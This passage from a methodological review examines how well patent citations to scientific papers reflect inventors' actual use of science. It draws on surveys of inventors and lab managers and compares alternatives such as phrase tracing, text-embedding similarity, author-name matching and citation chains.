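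Kuhn and colleagues contested this finding in 2023. One weakness is that a firm with thousands of patents may once have cited a document that the engineers and lawyer on a new application have never seen. Lampe found that applicants with larger portfolios were less likely to cite known documents, which forgetfulness explains at least as well as strategy does. The estimate also concerns earlier patents rather than papers, and an applicant has less to fear from a paper that only helped the inventors than from one that threatens the claims.

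### Are references in the text closer to the inventor?

If lawyers and examiners shape the references on a patent's front page, the written description might be a better place to look for the inventor's sources. Verluise and colleagues tested this with 49.5 million citations to earlier patents in the text of US patents and applications. They applied Thompson's method to patents granted between 2001 and 2010 and compared references within each patent.

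Compared with examiner citations, applicant citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a patent from the same country, and in-text citations were 7 points more likely. The distance to the cited inventors was also about 14 per cent shorter for applicant citations and about 67 per cent shorter for in-text citations. That distance was about half as long for in-text citations as for applicant citations.

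This gap exists partly because companies often discuss their own earlier patents in the description. About 22 per cent of in-text citations went to a patent that shared an owner with the citing patent, compared with 9 per cent of front-page citations. In a narrower sample without self-citations, in-text citations were still closer than applicant citations, but only by about 27 per cent.

Verluise and colleagues conclude that in-text citations are a cleaner record of what inventors know. This is plausible for citations to patents, but the evidence does not extend to citations to papers, where in-text citations are more distant than front-page ones. Marx and Fuegi took this distance, too, as a sign that the inventor chose the reference. If both nearness and distance can count as evidence of the inventor's choice, neither is very strong evidence alone.

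Another test by Verluise and colleagues was less favourable to in-text citations. They repeated a study by Balsmeier and colleagues of 1,621 patents in which one of several inventors had died between application and grant. Later inventors who lived near the deceased should cite the patent less often than those near the surviving co-inventors, because they had lost a local source of knowledge about it. Within 30 miles, front-page citations fell by 15 to 25 per cent and in-text citations by 9 to 15 per cent.

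If in-text citations were a purer record of personal contact than front-page ones, one might expect them to fall further. There are only 6,360 in-text citations, against 34,586 on the front page, so the difference could be due to chance. Verluise and colleagues suggest that front-page lists include marginal references that inventors pick up through local contacts. If so, the front page contains some real knowledge flows that are missing from the text.

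### What patent lawyers report

Verluise and colleagues also asked US patent lawyers where references come from. Their emails reached about 895 lawyers, and 92 completed the survey. For each kind of reference, the lawyers estimated what share the applicant supplied and how much of that share came from the inventors.

For earlier patents, the answers imply that inventors supplied 29 to 38 per cent of the in-text references and 20 to 29 per cent of those on the information disclosure statement, from which applicant citations are drawn. An in-text reference was therefore 19 to 44 per cent more likely than one on the statement to come from the inventor. The range comes from analysing the answers in different ways, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for each estimate in it includes the possibility of no difference.

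Inventors supply more of the papers, but the location of the reference matters less for papers. The lawyers' answers imply that inventors supplied 54 to 57 per cent of the papers cited in the text and 50 to 57 per cent of those on the disclosure statement. In-text references to papers were 10 to 17 per cent more likely to come from the inventor, but this difference is barely distinguishable from zero.

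Combining these answers with the examiners' shares gives a rough idea of where 100 typical references on a US front page come from:

| Source of the reference | Cited patents | Cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | about 42 | about 10 |
| Applicant label, supplied by an inventor | 12–17 | 45–51 |
| Applicant label, supplied by someone else | 41–46 | 39–45 |

These figures mix lawyers' recollections from 2024 with patents from the early 2000s, and many lawyers can only guess where their client found a reference. Still, a front-page citation to a paper is around three times as likely to have come from an inventor as one to an earlier patent, though only about half of the citations to papers came from inventors. An inventor who supplied a paper may also have found it after the work was done, so it would be useful to ask inventors about this directly.

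### Which references to keep

Which references to include depends on the research question. *Reliance on Science in Patenting* labels the references in its dataset, so an analyst can make that choice after downloading it.

| Question | References to keep |
|---|---|
| Did the inventors use this paper? | In-text and applicant citations. Set examiner citations aside, unless an inventor on the patent wrote the paper. |
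| How many papers from a funder or field did industry use? | The same, with a separate total for papers that appear only on front pages. |
| Does use differ between places or periods? | The same, from one patent office, with a check that changes in legal practice do not explain the result. |
| How closely is a technology related to science? | All citations, with the examiners' shown separately because they can even out differences between fields. |
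| How valuable is a patent that others cite? | All citations it receives, with the examiners' counted separately. |

The last row should include examiner citations because they may measure value better than applicant citations do. Hegde and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner citations, applicant citations, and the private value of patents*, found that examiner citations better predict whether the owner of the cited patent will pay to renew it. Examiners presumably cite a patent repeatedly because it blocks other applications, which is worth money to its owner. This doesn't show that papers cited by examiners are more useful to industry.

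For US patents granted before 2001, an analyst cannot separate front-page citations by who added them. In-text citations are the better choice for those years because the examiner does not write the description. If a conclusion rests on only a few links, reading the passage around each one is worthwhile, because a sentence saying that the inventors followed a paper's procedure is much better evidence of use than any label.

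## Testing citations against what inventors and research managers report

Patent lawyers can say who supplied a reference, but an inventor can supply a paper without having used it. A more direct test is to ask people what they used and compare their answers with what their patents cite. Some researchers pick a reference from a patent and ask the inventor about it, which can reveal citations to papers the inventor didn't use (false positives). Others ask inventors or research managers how much they relied on science, then check whether their patents cite any, which can reveal uses of science that citations miss (false negatives).

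### Asking inventors about particular references

*Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, 2000) reports one of the best-known surveys. It began with a remark by a research manager, who couldn't let economists talk to the company's scientists but couldn't stop them from writing to the addresses printed on the scientists' patents. The survey asked inventors of US patents granted in 1993 about three earlier patents each and described all three as cited, though the inventor's patent cited only two. The third was a placebo, an uncited patent from the same technology class and year as one of the cited patents. The survey received 166 full or partial responses.

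More than 80 per cent of respondents gave the placebo patent the lowest possible rating for familiarity. For the patents they had cited, 28 per cent chose one of the two highest ratings, and just under half said they knew little or nothing about the invention. About 38 per cent had learned of the cited invention before or during their own work, and about a third only after they had essentially finished. The rest first heard of it from the questionnaire. From all the questions together, Jaffe and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of the answers indicated a fairly clear flow of knowledge, a quarter indicated a possible flow and half indicated none.

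About 60 per cent of respondents named a specific way in which the cited invention had helped them, but only 38 per cent had learned of it in time to use it. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Perhaps some respondents counted help with drafting the application, or assumed that a patent they had cited must have been useful. The placebo is useful here because it shows how people answer when there is probably nothing to report.

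That survey covered citations to earlier patents, many of which come from examiners. *Toward a better understanding of front-page and full-text patent references to science* proposes a larger survey and reports a pilot survey of inventors, with similar questions about papers. The organisers started with a random sample of 1,700 US patents issued in 2016 that cited at least one paper. They found working email addresses for 1,056 inventors, and 122 replied.

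| Inventor's answer about the cited paper | Cited on the front page | Cited in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Very familiar with it | 33% | 42% |
| Learned of it before or during the work | 36% | 42% |
| Read it or saw it presented | 47% | 59% |
| Very closely related to the invention | 14% | 5% |
| A tool or technique used in the work | 25% | 20% |
| Background knowledge | 40% | 46% |
| Crucial to the invention | 19% | 6% |

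Well under half of the inventors had known of the cited paper in time for it to help them, regardless of where in the patent it was cited. Even so, these inventors knew the cited papers much better than the inventors in the earlier survey knew the cited patents.

Inventors were more familiar with the papers cited in the text, but described fewer of them as crucial. An inventor may know a paper well and cite it only as background, which complicates the case for in-text citations as the better record of an inventor's sources. But the pilot is too small to settle this, and few of the differences in the table are statistically significant. If the 122 replies divided about evenly, 19 per cent is roughly a dozen people and 6 per cent about four.

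In 33 interviews published in 2014, Belgian inventors went through the scientific references in their patents. The inventors worked in nanotechnology, biotechnology and the life sciences, at companies and research institutes. They judged about half of the references to be unimportant or only background. This figure is often quoted, but it comes from only 14 patents with an average of 3.9 references each, or about 55 in all.

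### Asking people how much they relied on science

The same Belgian inventors said that scientific knowledge had inspired about half of their inventions. Thirty per cent of the patents on those inventions contained no scientific references. If each interview covered one invention, 30 per cent is about five patents.

In *Science dependence of technologies*, Tijssen (2002) used a national mail survey of inventors in the Netherlands and judged citations more harshly. About 20 per cent of private-sector innovations drew at least partly on public research. Citations to basic research were such a poor guide to an invention's dependence on science that Tijssen called them invalid indicators.

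The most detailed test, in *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012), compares whole laboratories' patents with their managers' answers to a 1994 survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers asked managers of industrial research and development labs in the United States what share of their lab's projects over the previous three years had used findings from public research, meaning research at universities, government labs and similar institutions. Managers chose one of five bands, from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

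They first had to work out which lab each patent came from, since a large company may have several labs. They took patents applied for between 1991 and 1993, matched the owner's name to the company, and kept a patent only if at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of the lab. This produced 676 labs with patents. They then looked for citations to public research, meaning patents owned by a US university, government lab, research institute or hospital, or papers with at least one author at such a place. Papers and other publications made up nearly 80 per cent of these citations.

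Citations reflected differences between industries well. The share of an industry's patents that cited public research had a correlation of 0.87 with the average use of such research that its managers reported, where 1 would be a perfect match. Biotechnology ranked highest on both measures. Citations were much less informative about labs within the same industry, where the best citation measure had a correlation of only 0.16 with managers' reports and so accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation between labs.

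### Why the two measures disagree

Roach and Cohen wanted to know whether this gap was random noise or something more systematic. They divided the possible causes into errors of omission, in which a lab uses public research without citing it, and errors of commission, in which a lab cites public research for reasons unrelated to use. Their model, slightly simplified, looks like this:

true use = aX + bY

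citations = aX + gP + v

X stands for uses that tend to leave citations, such as reading papers, and Y for uses that don't, such as hiring a professor as a consultant. P stands for the lab's habits in patenting and citing, v is random noise, and a, b and g are the weights on each factor. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the error in the citation measure:

error = gP − bY + v

Over enough labs, v averages out, but bY and gP do not. Because bY is part of true use, the undercount is largest in labs that learn the most through uncited channels. The term gP raises the count for labs that cite generously, however little they learn.

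To find out what belongs in X, Y and P, Roach and Cohen used regressions to relate the same features of each lab to its manager's reported use of public research and, separately, to its citations. The regressions controlled for industry, research spending and number of patents. The table shows the results for citations to papers and other publications. "No" means they found no statistically reliable association.

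| Feature of the lab | Manager reports more use | Patents cite more papers |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from publications, conferences and informal contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Learns from consulting, contract research and joint projects | Yes | No |
| Gets ideas for new projects from public research | Yes | Yes |
| Gets help with existing projects from public research | Yes | No |
| Spends more on applied research | Yes | Yes |
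| Spends more on basic research | Yes | No |
| Employs a larger share of PhDs and MDs | Yes | Yes |
| Finds patents effective at protecting its inventions | No | Yes |
| Cites more prior art of other kinds | No | Yes |
| Finds secrecy effective at protecting its inventions | No | No, it cites fewer |

The omissions make sense because a consultant's advice usually leaves no document to cite, and basic research seldom leads directly to a patent. A patent describes the finished product, so it may never mention research that helped the team solve a technical problem along the way. Even where citations increase with use, the increase is small. A one-standard-deviation rise in a lab's reliance on publications and other open channels was associated with a 183 per cent rise in reported use but only 17 per cent more citations to papers. These percentages come from different kinds of regression, so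 they are only roughly comparable.

The largest source of errors of commission was a lab's general habit of citing. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of other references per patent was associated with 70.5 per cent more citations to public-research papers. A one-standard-deviation change in managers' ratings of how well patents or secrecy worked was associated with a change of only about 12 per cent.

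The effect of PhDs is harder to interpret. Labs with more of them cited more papers than their managers' reports of use would predict. One of the researchers heard in interviews with inventors and patent lawyers that people with academic training cite generously out of habit, which may explain the difference. But PhDs may also be better at recognising where an idea came from, in which case the managers' reports understate how much the labs used research.

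### Papers are a better guide than patents

Citations to papers tracked managers' reports more closely than citations to universities' patents did. After allowing for the other features, a one-standard-deviation increase in reported use went with 20.7 per cent more citations to papers and 8.1 per cent more to patents. When Roach and Cohen divided the labs into five industry groups, citations to papers were reliably associated with reported use in biomedicine, chemicals, and computing and communications, but not in machinery or electrical equipment. Citations to patents were not reliably associated with reported use in any group. Counting both kinds of citation together gave a worse measure than counting citations to papers alone.

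Citations added by examiners do not seem to explain why patents did so poorly. The original data did not identify which citations examiners had added, so Roach and Cohen matched 351 of the labs to patents filed in 2001. Removing the examiners' citations from those patents did not improve the result.

In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso later revisited the same survey with newer citation data for 646 labs. The number of papers cited per patent still predicted managers' answers, even within industries. But 54 per cent of the labs had no patents that cited a paper, so citations could not separate heavy users of research from light ones among them.

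Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi (2017), in *On the Measurement of Knowledge Flows with Patent Citations*, ran a similar test on 13,470 European patent applications, using a different survey to check how well citations reflect what firms learn from each other. Inventors had rated customers, suppliers, competitors and other firms as sources of knowledge for a particular invention. Those who had worked with another firm under a formal contract gave much higher ratings, but their patents did not cite other firms any more often. Patents with more claims, or with equivalents in more countries, did cite other firms more often, although their inventors had not reported learning more from them. Corsino and colleagues also repeated Roach and Cohen's analysis for public research and got consistent results. Citations were a better measure of what firms learned from public research than of what they learned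 from each other.

### What "perhaps by half" means

Roach and Cohen also estimated how much these errors matter when researchers use citations to measure the effect of public research on innovation. They predicted each lab's reported use of public research from the share of its patents that cited public-research papers. They then used the difference between the reported and predicted use as a proxy for use that citations had missed. Finally, they examined how both the citations and the missed use related to the lab's innovative performance, which they measured by counting its patents and giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

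Both were associated with better performance, and their estimated effects were about the same size. Citations alone would show only one of these effects. Roach and Cohen therefore suggest that citations may understate the influence of public research on industrial research "perhaps by half".

Arts and Melluso restate this as citations capturing only about half of science's contribution to firms' innovation performance. That is a firmer claim than the original, which Roach and Cohen call illustrative. The half refers to an estimated effect on patented output in one regression, not to the share of inventors' source papers that patents cite. The true shortfall could well be larger. Citations help define both the cause and the outcome in this regression, which probably inflates their apparent effect. The analysis also leaves out labs with no patents, which were about 24 per cent of the labs in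 the full survey that used public research.

### Two error rates that cannot be combined

According to Arts and Melluso's summary of the inventor surveys, between 30 and 65 per cent of patents whose inventors reported relying on science cite no papers, and roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the papers that patents cite were not important to the invention. The lower end of each range matches the Belgian interviews. The 65 per cent appears to come from Tijssen's survey, and the 70 per cent from a 2024 working paper by Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat.

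These ranges can't be combined into one figure for how accurate patent citations are. To see why, take 1,000 patents and suppose that the inventors of 500 relied on science, and that 400 of the 1,000 patents cite an average of four papers each, which makes 1,600 citations.

| What is counted | Total | Errors at the low end | Errors at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents whose inventors relied on science | 500 | 150 cite no paper | 325 cite no paper |
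| Citations to papers | 1,600 | 800 to unimportant papers | 1,120 to unimportant papers |

The first row counts patents and the second counts citations, so the rows have no common total to divide by, and adding 150 patents to 800 citations doesn't give a meaningful number of mistakes.

The rates also don't show how citations to important papers are distributed across patents, which an accuracy figure would need to include. With values from the middle of each range, 200 of the 500 science-based patents cite no paper, and 960 of the 1,600 citations are to unimportant papers. That leaves 300 patents that cite papers and 640 citations to important ones. If those 640 citations are spread evenly, each of the 300 patents has about two. But they could all belong to 100 patents with long citation lists. The other 200 would then cite only unimportant papers, and the first rate would still count them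 as successes because it measures only whether a patent cites any paper.

Neither rate shows how many of the important papers are missing. If the inventors drew on 1,500 important papers, counting a paper once for each patent that used it, then 640 correct links would give a recall of 43 per cent. If they drew on 3,000, recall would be 21 per cent. None of these surveys provides that total, and few inventors could list every paper that had helped them.

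### How far to trust the answers

Neither range is precise, because the surveys have errors of their own, some of them from faulty memory. Jaffe and colleagues found that inventors reported more contact with older placebo patents than with recent ones. Since nobody had cited the placebos, the most likely explanation is that people make more mistakes about the distant past. The Carnegie Mellon managers had to recall three years of projects, some of which they may not have known well, and they may have wanted to appear in touch with the latest science. Roach and Cohen argue only that the managers' answers and citations probably go wrong for different reasons, which makes comparing them informative. They do not claim that the answers are more accurate.

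That argument is weaker for some rows of their table than for others. The same manager reported both how much the lab used public research and how much it valued consultants. A manager who is enthusiastic about universities might give high answers to both, creating an association even if consulting contributed little. Roach and Cohen reply that many of the survey's answers are unrelated to one another, and that unrelated questions usually came between the relevant ones. Enthusiasm is therefore unlikely to explain the whole association, but it may exaggerate how much citations miss.

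Few people answer these surveys. The pilot on papers had a response rate of about 12 per cent, and many of those who didn't reply were wary of clicking an unknown link. Inventors outside universities and outside the United States were slightly less likely to respond. Academics presumably know the literature better than most inventors, so the pilot may overstate how familiar inventors are with the papers they cite. It may also understate this familiarity, because it contacted one inventor per patent and a co-inventor may have known a paper that the respondent did not.

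The biggest difficulty is defining "important". The Belgian figure groups background papers with unimportant ones, although an inventor may well have read and used a background paper. The pilot's question was whether a paper was crucial, which is closer to whether the invention depended on it. The share of citations that fail therefore depends on the question asked. The 50 to 70 per cent range is a reasonable guide to how many cited papers mattered little, but it probably overstates the false positives, if that means papers nobody used.

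A similar problem affects the 30 to 65 per cent range. An inventor who said they relied on science may have meant a university course, a textbook or a conversation with a colleague, so a patent that cites no paper has not necessarily left one out.

### When errors cancel

Some of these errors offset each other in totals. In the example above, 500 patents relied on science and 400 cited papers, so the count of citing patents is only 20 per cent too low, even though citations misclassify 300 of the 1,000 patents. The 100 patents that cited papers without relying on science offset half of the 200 that relied on science without citing papers.

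Jaffe and colleagues concluded on similar grounds that citations, though noisy, can show how much knowledge passes between countries or between types of organisation. The correlation of 0.87 across industries supports this. But comparisons between groups are reliable only if errors are about equally common in each. Suppose two funders have each supported research that 500 patents relied on. The first funder's researchers publish their results, and 30 per cent of the patents cite no paper. The second funder's researchers mostly advise companies in private, and 65 per cent of the patents cite none. The first funder would have 350 citing patents and the second 175, so the first would look twice as influential.

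The same applies to comparisons over time, because lawyers' citing habits change. In a regression, random error in citations makes the results less precise when citations are the outcome, and tends to shrink the estimated effect when they are the explanatory variable. Systematic error can bias the estimate in either direction. Roach and Cohen recommend adding measures of what citations miss, such as a firm's consulting contracts with universities or its spending on basic research.

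A single paper may have too few citations for errors to cancel out. If each citation has a 60 per cent chance of being unimportant, a paper with one citation probably did not matter to the patent that cites it. With five citations, the chance that none mattered falls to about 8 per cent, provided the citations are independent. They would not be if they all came from one company's standard list of references.

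## Finding uses of a paper that no citation records

Surveys suggest that patents leave many uses of science uncited, but the surveys seldom identify the papers. To find out whether industry used a particular uncited paper, an analyst has to look for some other trace. It might be a term from the paper in a later patent, a close resemblance between the two texts, a name that appears on both, or a chain of citations that reaches the paper through other documents. All four methods find links that are missing from a list of direct citations, but they also produce many links where nobody used the paper.

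### Tracing a paper's vocabulary

Scientists usually have to name what they discover. The term "epidermal growth factor" first appeared in a 1967 paper co-written by the biochemist Stanley Cohen, and more than 23,000 US patents have since used it. Inventors who use such a term may have learned something that began with the paper that introduced it, even if they don't cite that paper.

Arts and Melluso turned this idea into a dataset in four steps:

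1. They started with about 27 million noun phrases, such as "monoclonal antibody", from the titles and abstracts of 75.3 million papers published between 1901 and 2023. Each phrase is credited to the first paper that used it.
2. They had a language model score how likely each phrase was to name a new scientific idea, and dropped the 8.9 per cent with the lowest score.
3. They searched for the phrases in the full text of 7.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2023.
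4. They set aside phrases that had appeared in a patent before any paper, which was 43 per cent of the phrases found in both. "Interleukin-7", for example, comes from a patent that the company Immunex filed in 1988.

The average patent contains 255 different noun phrases, 32 of which came from science. Almost all patents (96 per cent) contain at least one scientific phrase, but only 22 per cent cite a paper. One phrase out of 255 is weak evidence that a patent relies on science, so these figures don't show that about three-quarters of patents rely on science without citing it. University patents should depend on science more than others do, yet 98.7 per cent of them contain a scientific phrase, compared with 96.2 per cent of other patents. The number of scientific phrases distinguishes the two groups much better, with an average of 103 in university patents and 29 in the rest.

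To test individual links, Arts and Melluso drew 100,000 phrases at random, which gave them 7.1 million pairs, each matching a patent with the paper that introduced one of its phrases. They compared each patent with a control from the same years and technology subclass that did not contain the phrase. Citations to the paper were rare in both groups, but the patents with the phrase were 67 times as likely to cite it (0.34 per cent against 0.005 per cent). Their inventors also lived 303 miles closer to the paper's authors on average than the controls' inventors did.

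In the Carnegie Mellon survey, labs whose managers reported more use of public research had more scientific phrases in their patents. This was also true among the 349 labs whose patents cited no papers, although the evidence for that group is weaker in comparisons within the same industry.

### When a scientific term becomes an ordinary word

The scientific phrases that appear in the most patents include "polyester" (324,000 patents), "ethernet" (238,000) and "silicone" (230,000). An engineer who specifies a polyester strap relies on the chemistry that produced polyester, but probably learned the word from a supplier or a shirt label rather than from the first paper to mention it. Since the scientific phrases in a patent are 46 years old on average, many of them are probably familiar terms like "polyester" rather than names of recent discoveries.

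The link to the source paper is much stronger for new terms. The patent application came within five years of the paper in 1.5 per cent of the 7.1 million pairs. In these pairs, 6.4 per cent of the patents cited the paper, compared with about 0.25 per cent in pairs with a longer gap. In about 12 per cent of these pairs, an inventor was one of the paper's authors, had worked with one, or shared a collaborator with one, compared with 3 per cent of the controls.

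For old terms, the method may not identify the right source. The dataset includes papers going back to 1901, but only patents granted since 1976. If a patent from 1940 introduced a term, the dataset would credit the term to the first paper that repeated it.

The method also cannot trace most papers, because only 23 per cent introduced a phrase that passed the language model's filter. A paper may be very useful without coining a term, for example if it measures a known effect more accurately or shows that a popular approach fails.

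A phrase is therefore better evidence if it is recent and specialised, and if something else suggests that the inventors knew the paper. Arts and Melluso looked for such cases to see how often patents leave out the citation.

| How an inventor knew the paper that introduced the phrase | Pairs | Patents that cite the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Had cited it in an earlier patent | 764,835 | 56% |
| Had cited it in an earlier paper | 343,080 | 26% |
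| Had co-written it | 180,943 | 36% |

The discoverers of adiponectin, a hormone made by fat tissue, are in the last group. Their first patent on the hormone did not cite their own paper. The 56 per cent in the first group may be partly due to lawyers copying references from one application to the next.

These rates are good evidence that patents often omit papers their inventors know. They probably overstate how often patents omit papers their inventors used, because a chemist who once cited the first paper on a polymer may routinely name that polymer in ten later patents without drawing on the paper again.

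### Comparing whole texts

A patent can draw on a paper without repeating any of its special terms. Language models can pick up some of these cases by comparing whole texts. The model turns the title and abstract of each document into a vector, a list of numbers that places documents on similar subjects close together. An analyst then ranks the papers by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the patent's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

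similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose a patent has the vector (3, 4), one paper has (4, 3) and another has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The first paper scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the second scores 15 / 25 = 0.6, so the first ranks higher. Real vectors have many more numbers. Those Maddi and colleagues used to compare patents with the papers they cite have 768 each.

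Most such models had learned from either papers or patents, which use quite different language. Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, present Pat-SPECTER, a model meant for both. They started with SPECTER2, which had learned from citations between papers, and trained it further on the data used to train the patent model in *PaECTER* (2024).

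Those data cover 300,000 European patents, with five sets of three documents for each. A set contains the patent itself, an earlier patent that it cites, and one that it doesn't cite. Some of the uncited patents are easy to rule out and share only a broad technology class with the first. Others are harder, because one of the cited patents cites them. For each set, the training minimises this quantity, where d is the distance between two vectors:

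loss = max(0, d(patent, cited) − d(patent, uncited) + 1)

If the cited patent is at distance 2 and the uncited one at 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap between the two distances. Once the uncited patent is at least 1 further away than the cited one, the loss is zero.

Examiners chose all the citations in these patent data, so Pat-SPECTER's training on patents reflects what an examiner would consider relevant more than what an inventor would have read.

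Rose and colleagues compared eight models and also reported results for two more. In each test, a model ranked 30 papers by their similarity to a European patent. The patent cited five of these papers, and the other 25 were random papers that it didn't cite. The table shows each model's score from the better of two ways of running it. Mean average precision is 100 if the five cited papers always rank above the other 25.

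| Model | Learned from | Average rank of the first cited paper | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General text | 1.28 | 80.8 |
| SPECTER2 | Papers | 1.11 | 89.9 |
| PaECTER | Patents | 1.07 | 91.9 |
| GTE-large | General text | 1.07 | 93.2 |
| Pat-SPECTER | Papers, then patents | 1.06 | 93.1 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that Pat-SPECTER performed best, but GTE-large did about equally well and had slightly higher precision. The test was also easy. Random guessing would put the first cited paper at about rank 5, and even BERT, which had no special training for the task, did far better. A model that can tell a cited battery paper from a random paper on medieval history may still be unable to pick it out from a thousand other battery papers.

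In a harder test, Rose and colleagues took nearly 16 million actual citations from patents to papers and checked whether each cited paper was among the 1,000 most similar to the patent, out of all papers published up to the year the applicant filed it. Only 13 per cent were. Lawyers may have added some of the other citations out of caution. But inventors also use laboratory methods, statistical tools and materials from papers on quite different subjects, and a search for similar texts will usually miss those papers.

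Papers cited in US patents were about 7 percentage points less likely to be among the 1,000 most similar papers than those cited in European Patent Office patents, after controlling for technology and filing year. Rose and colleagues attribute this to the duty of disclosure, which encourages applicants to cite papers of little relevance. This can't be the whole explanation. They name only the United States and Israel as having such a duty, but Canada's gap was nearly as large as that of the United States, and Israel's was only half as large.

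Coverage is another problem. In the May 2024 version of OpenAlex, 45.5 per cent of works had no English abstract, so Pat-SPECTER could not compare them with anything.

### Similarity has no direction

The formula gives the same score if the patent and the paper are swapped, so the score cannot show which one influenced the other. Suppose a paper from 2010 closely resembles a patent filed in 2012. The inventors may have read the paper, or both teams may have built on the same 2008 paper or solved the same problem independently. The dates make it unlikely that the paper drew on the patent, but they don't distinguish between these explanations. Arts and Melluso make the related objection that a patent may be close to many papers in its field even though only one of them, or none, introduced the idea it uses.

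Pat-SPECTER's scores are also hard to interpret. They cluster around 0.86 and never fall below 0.7, so a score of 0.86 is ordinary. Rose and colleagues advise using the model only to rank documents, and they attribute the clustering to a kind of training also used for SPECTER2. This is another reason to give little weight to the tiny gap between open-access and paywalled papers that Maddi and colleagues measured with SPECTER2.

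For whole fields, timing can give some indication of the direction of influence. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, studied about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Koschnick measured influence between fields by comparing each field's past with its future, and found that by the middle of the eighteenth century science and technology appeared to be making each other more innovative. As a placebo test, Koschnick looked for the same pattern in the influence of 14 fields that should have had little to do with it, such as poetry and drama, and did not find it.

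A single paper has no such past and future to compare, but an analyst could still run a placebo test by comparing the patent with papers published shortly after its filing date, which the inventors could hardly have read. If these later papers are as similar to the patent as earlier papers are, the similarity is no evidence that the inventors read the earlier ones.

### Finding patents by a paper's own authors

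Researchers sometimes both publish and patent a discovery. Rose and colleagues note that in most of these patent-paper pairs, neither document cites the other. One reason is that European inventors generally have to file before they publish. In the United States, inventors can file up to 12 months after publication.

Pairs are also hard to find by their wording. *Pap2Pat* (2024) studied about 1,800 pairs and found that the paper and patent shared only 8.3 per cent of their four-word sequences. The papers contained more about experiments, and the patents contained more about applications and practical benefits.

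Lippert and Förstner (2024), in *Patent-publication pairs for the detection of knowledge transfer from research to industry*, instead began with names. They matched medical papers to European patents first filed between 2000 and 2005:

1. They reduced every name to a surname and initials, and looked for papers and patents with a name in common.
2. They kept a paper only if it appeared between six and eighteen months after the patent filing. They also used the authors' and inventors' countries where they had them.
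3. They discarded patents in technology classes that medical research rarely leads to.
4. They accepted a pair if it had at least three names in common or at least one shared reference. Otherwise, they kept up to three of the closest matches, provided that the medical terms in the two texts were similar enough.

Suppose Okafor, Lindqvist and Rao file a patent in March 2002 and publish a paper with two colleagues in January 2003. The method accepts the pair because the documents are ten months apart and share three names. If the only matching name were "J. Smith", the pair would also need a shared reference or similar text to be accepted.

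Matching by name alone gives absurd results, linking some patents to more than a thousand papers. Lippert and Förstner point out that a Klaus Lippert and a Karl Lippert would both become "K Lippert". They checked by hand a random selection of the pairs left after all the filtering. About half of the pairs with one name in common were clearly false. About 10 per cent of those with two names in common were false, and none of those with four or more were. They had no independent list of true pairs, so they could not estimate how many the method missed.

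An analyst who works with US patents can use *Reliance on Science*, which pairs patents with papers about the same invention through 2021. Each pair has a confidence score from 1 to 4 and the number of days between the patent's filing and the paper's publication. For pairs with the highest score, Pat-SPECTER ranked the right paper among the 1,000 most similar about 90 per cent of the time, and the median rank of those papers was 7. For all pairs, the right paper was in the top 1,000 about three-quarters of the time. Similarity is quite good at finding a paper about the same invention, but this is a much narrower task than finding everything the inventors used.

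A patent-paper pair shows that some of the same people disclosed the same work in two places. Both documents describe what happened in the laboratory, so the pair doesn't show that the patent came from the paper. It also isn't evidence that anyone outside the team used the research. A university that counted its pairs would measure how often its researchers patent their own discoveries.

Patent-paper pairs can also correct citation counts. A later inventor who builds on the discovery may cite the patent but not the paper, so the paper looks unused. Counting all later patents that cite either document, each only once, gives a fuller total.

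### Following chains of citations

Knowledge can also reach an invention in stages. Suppose a paper describes a new polymer, a patent on a membrane made from that polymer cites the paper, and a patent on a water filter that uses the membrane cites the membrane patent. The filter patent doesn't cite the paper, but is only two citation steps away from it.

In *The dual frontier* (2017), Ahmadpoor and Jones counted these steps for 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. They found that 61 per cent of patents connect back to at least one paper, and that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation connect forward to a later patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. Jones told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that he would not have expected the 80 per cent figure to be so high.

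The figure is less surprising given how quickly citations branch out. If every patent cites ten earlier ones, a patent reaches ten others in one step, 100 in two and 1,000 in three. About 21 per cent of patents cite a paper on the front page. If every patent were equally likely to cite a paper, the chance that at least one of ten cited patents does so would be 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91 per cent. The connected share is lower in practice because patents that cite papers tend to cite one another. But with enough steps, a chain will link most patents to some paper, even if very little knowledge passed along it.

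The evidence also gets weaker with each step. In the inventor surveys, about half of the cited patents and papers had mattered little or not at all. If each link in a three-step chain has an independent 50% chance of reflecting real influence, all three do only one time in eight. Even when all three do, different knowledge may have passed along each link. The water filter might use only the membrane's plastic frame from the earlier patent and nothing that came from the polymer paper.

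Short chains are some evidence that a patent used a paper. In Arts and Melluso's random sample of phrases, 0.30 per cent of the patents that used a paper's phrase cited another patent that cited the paper, compared with 0.015 per cent of the controls. For chains that ran through another paper, the shares were 1.25 and 0.075 per cent. The method is also useful for comparing large groups of patents. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2024) combined these distances with stock market estimates of what 1.2 million US patents were worth to their owners, and found that patents based on science were more valuable.

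For a single paper, it would be wise to follow chains for no more than two steps and to check how many unrelated papers of the same age and field are just as close to the same patent. A claim that a paper "connects to" thousands of patents means little without the chain lengths and this comparison.

### Choosing a method

The methods work better together. For example, a similarity search can produce a list of candidates, and an analyst can then check each one for a recent term from the paper or an inventor who had cited the paper earlier.

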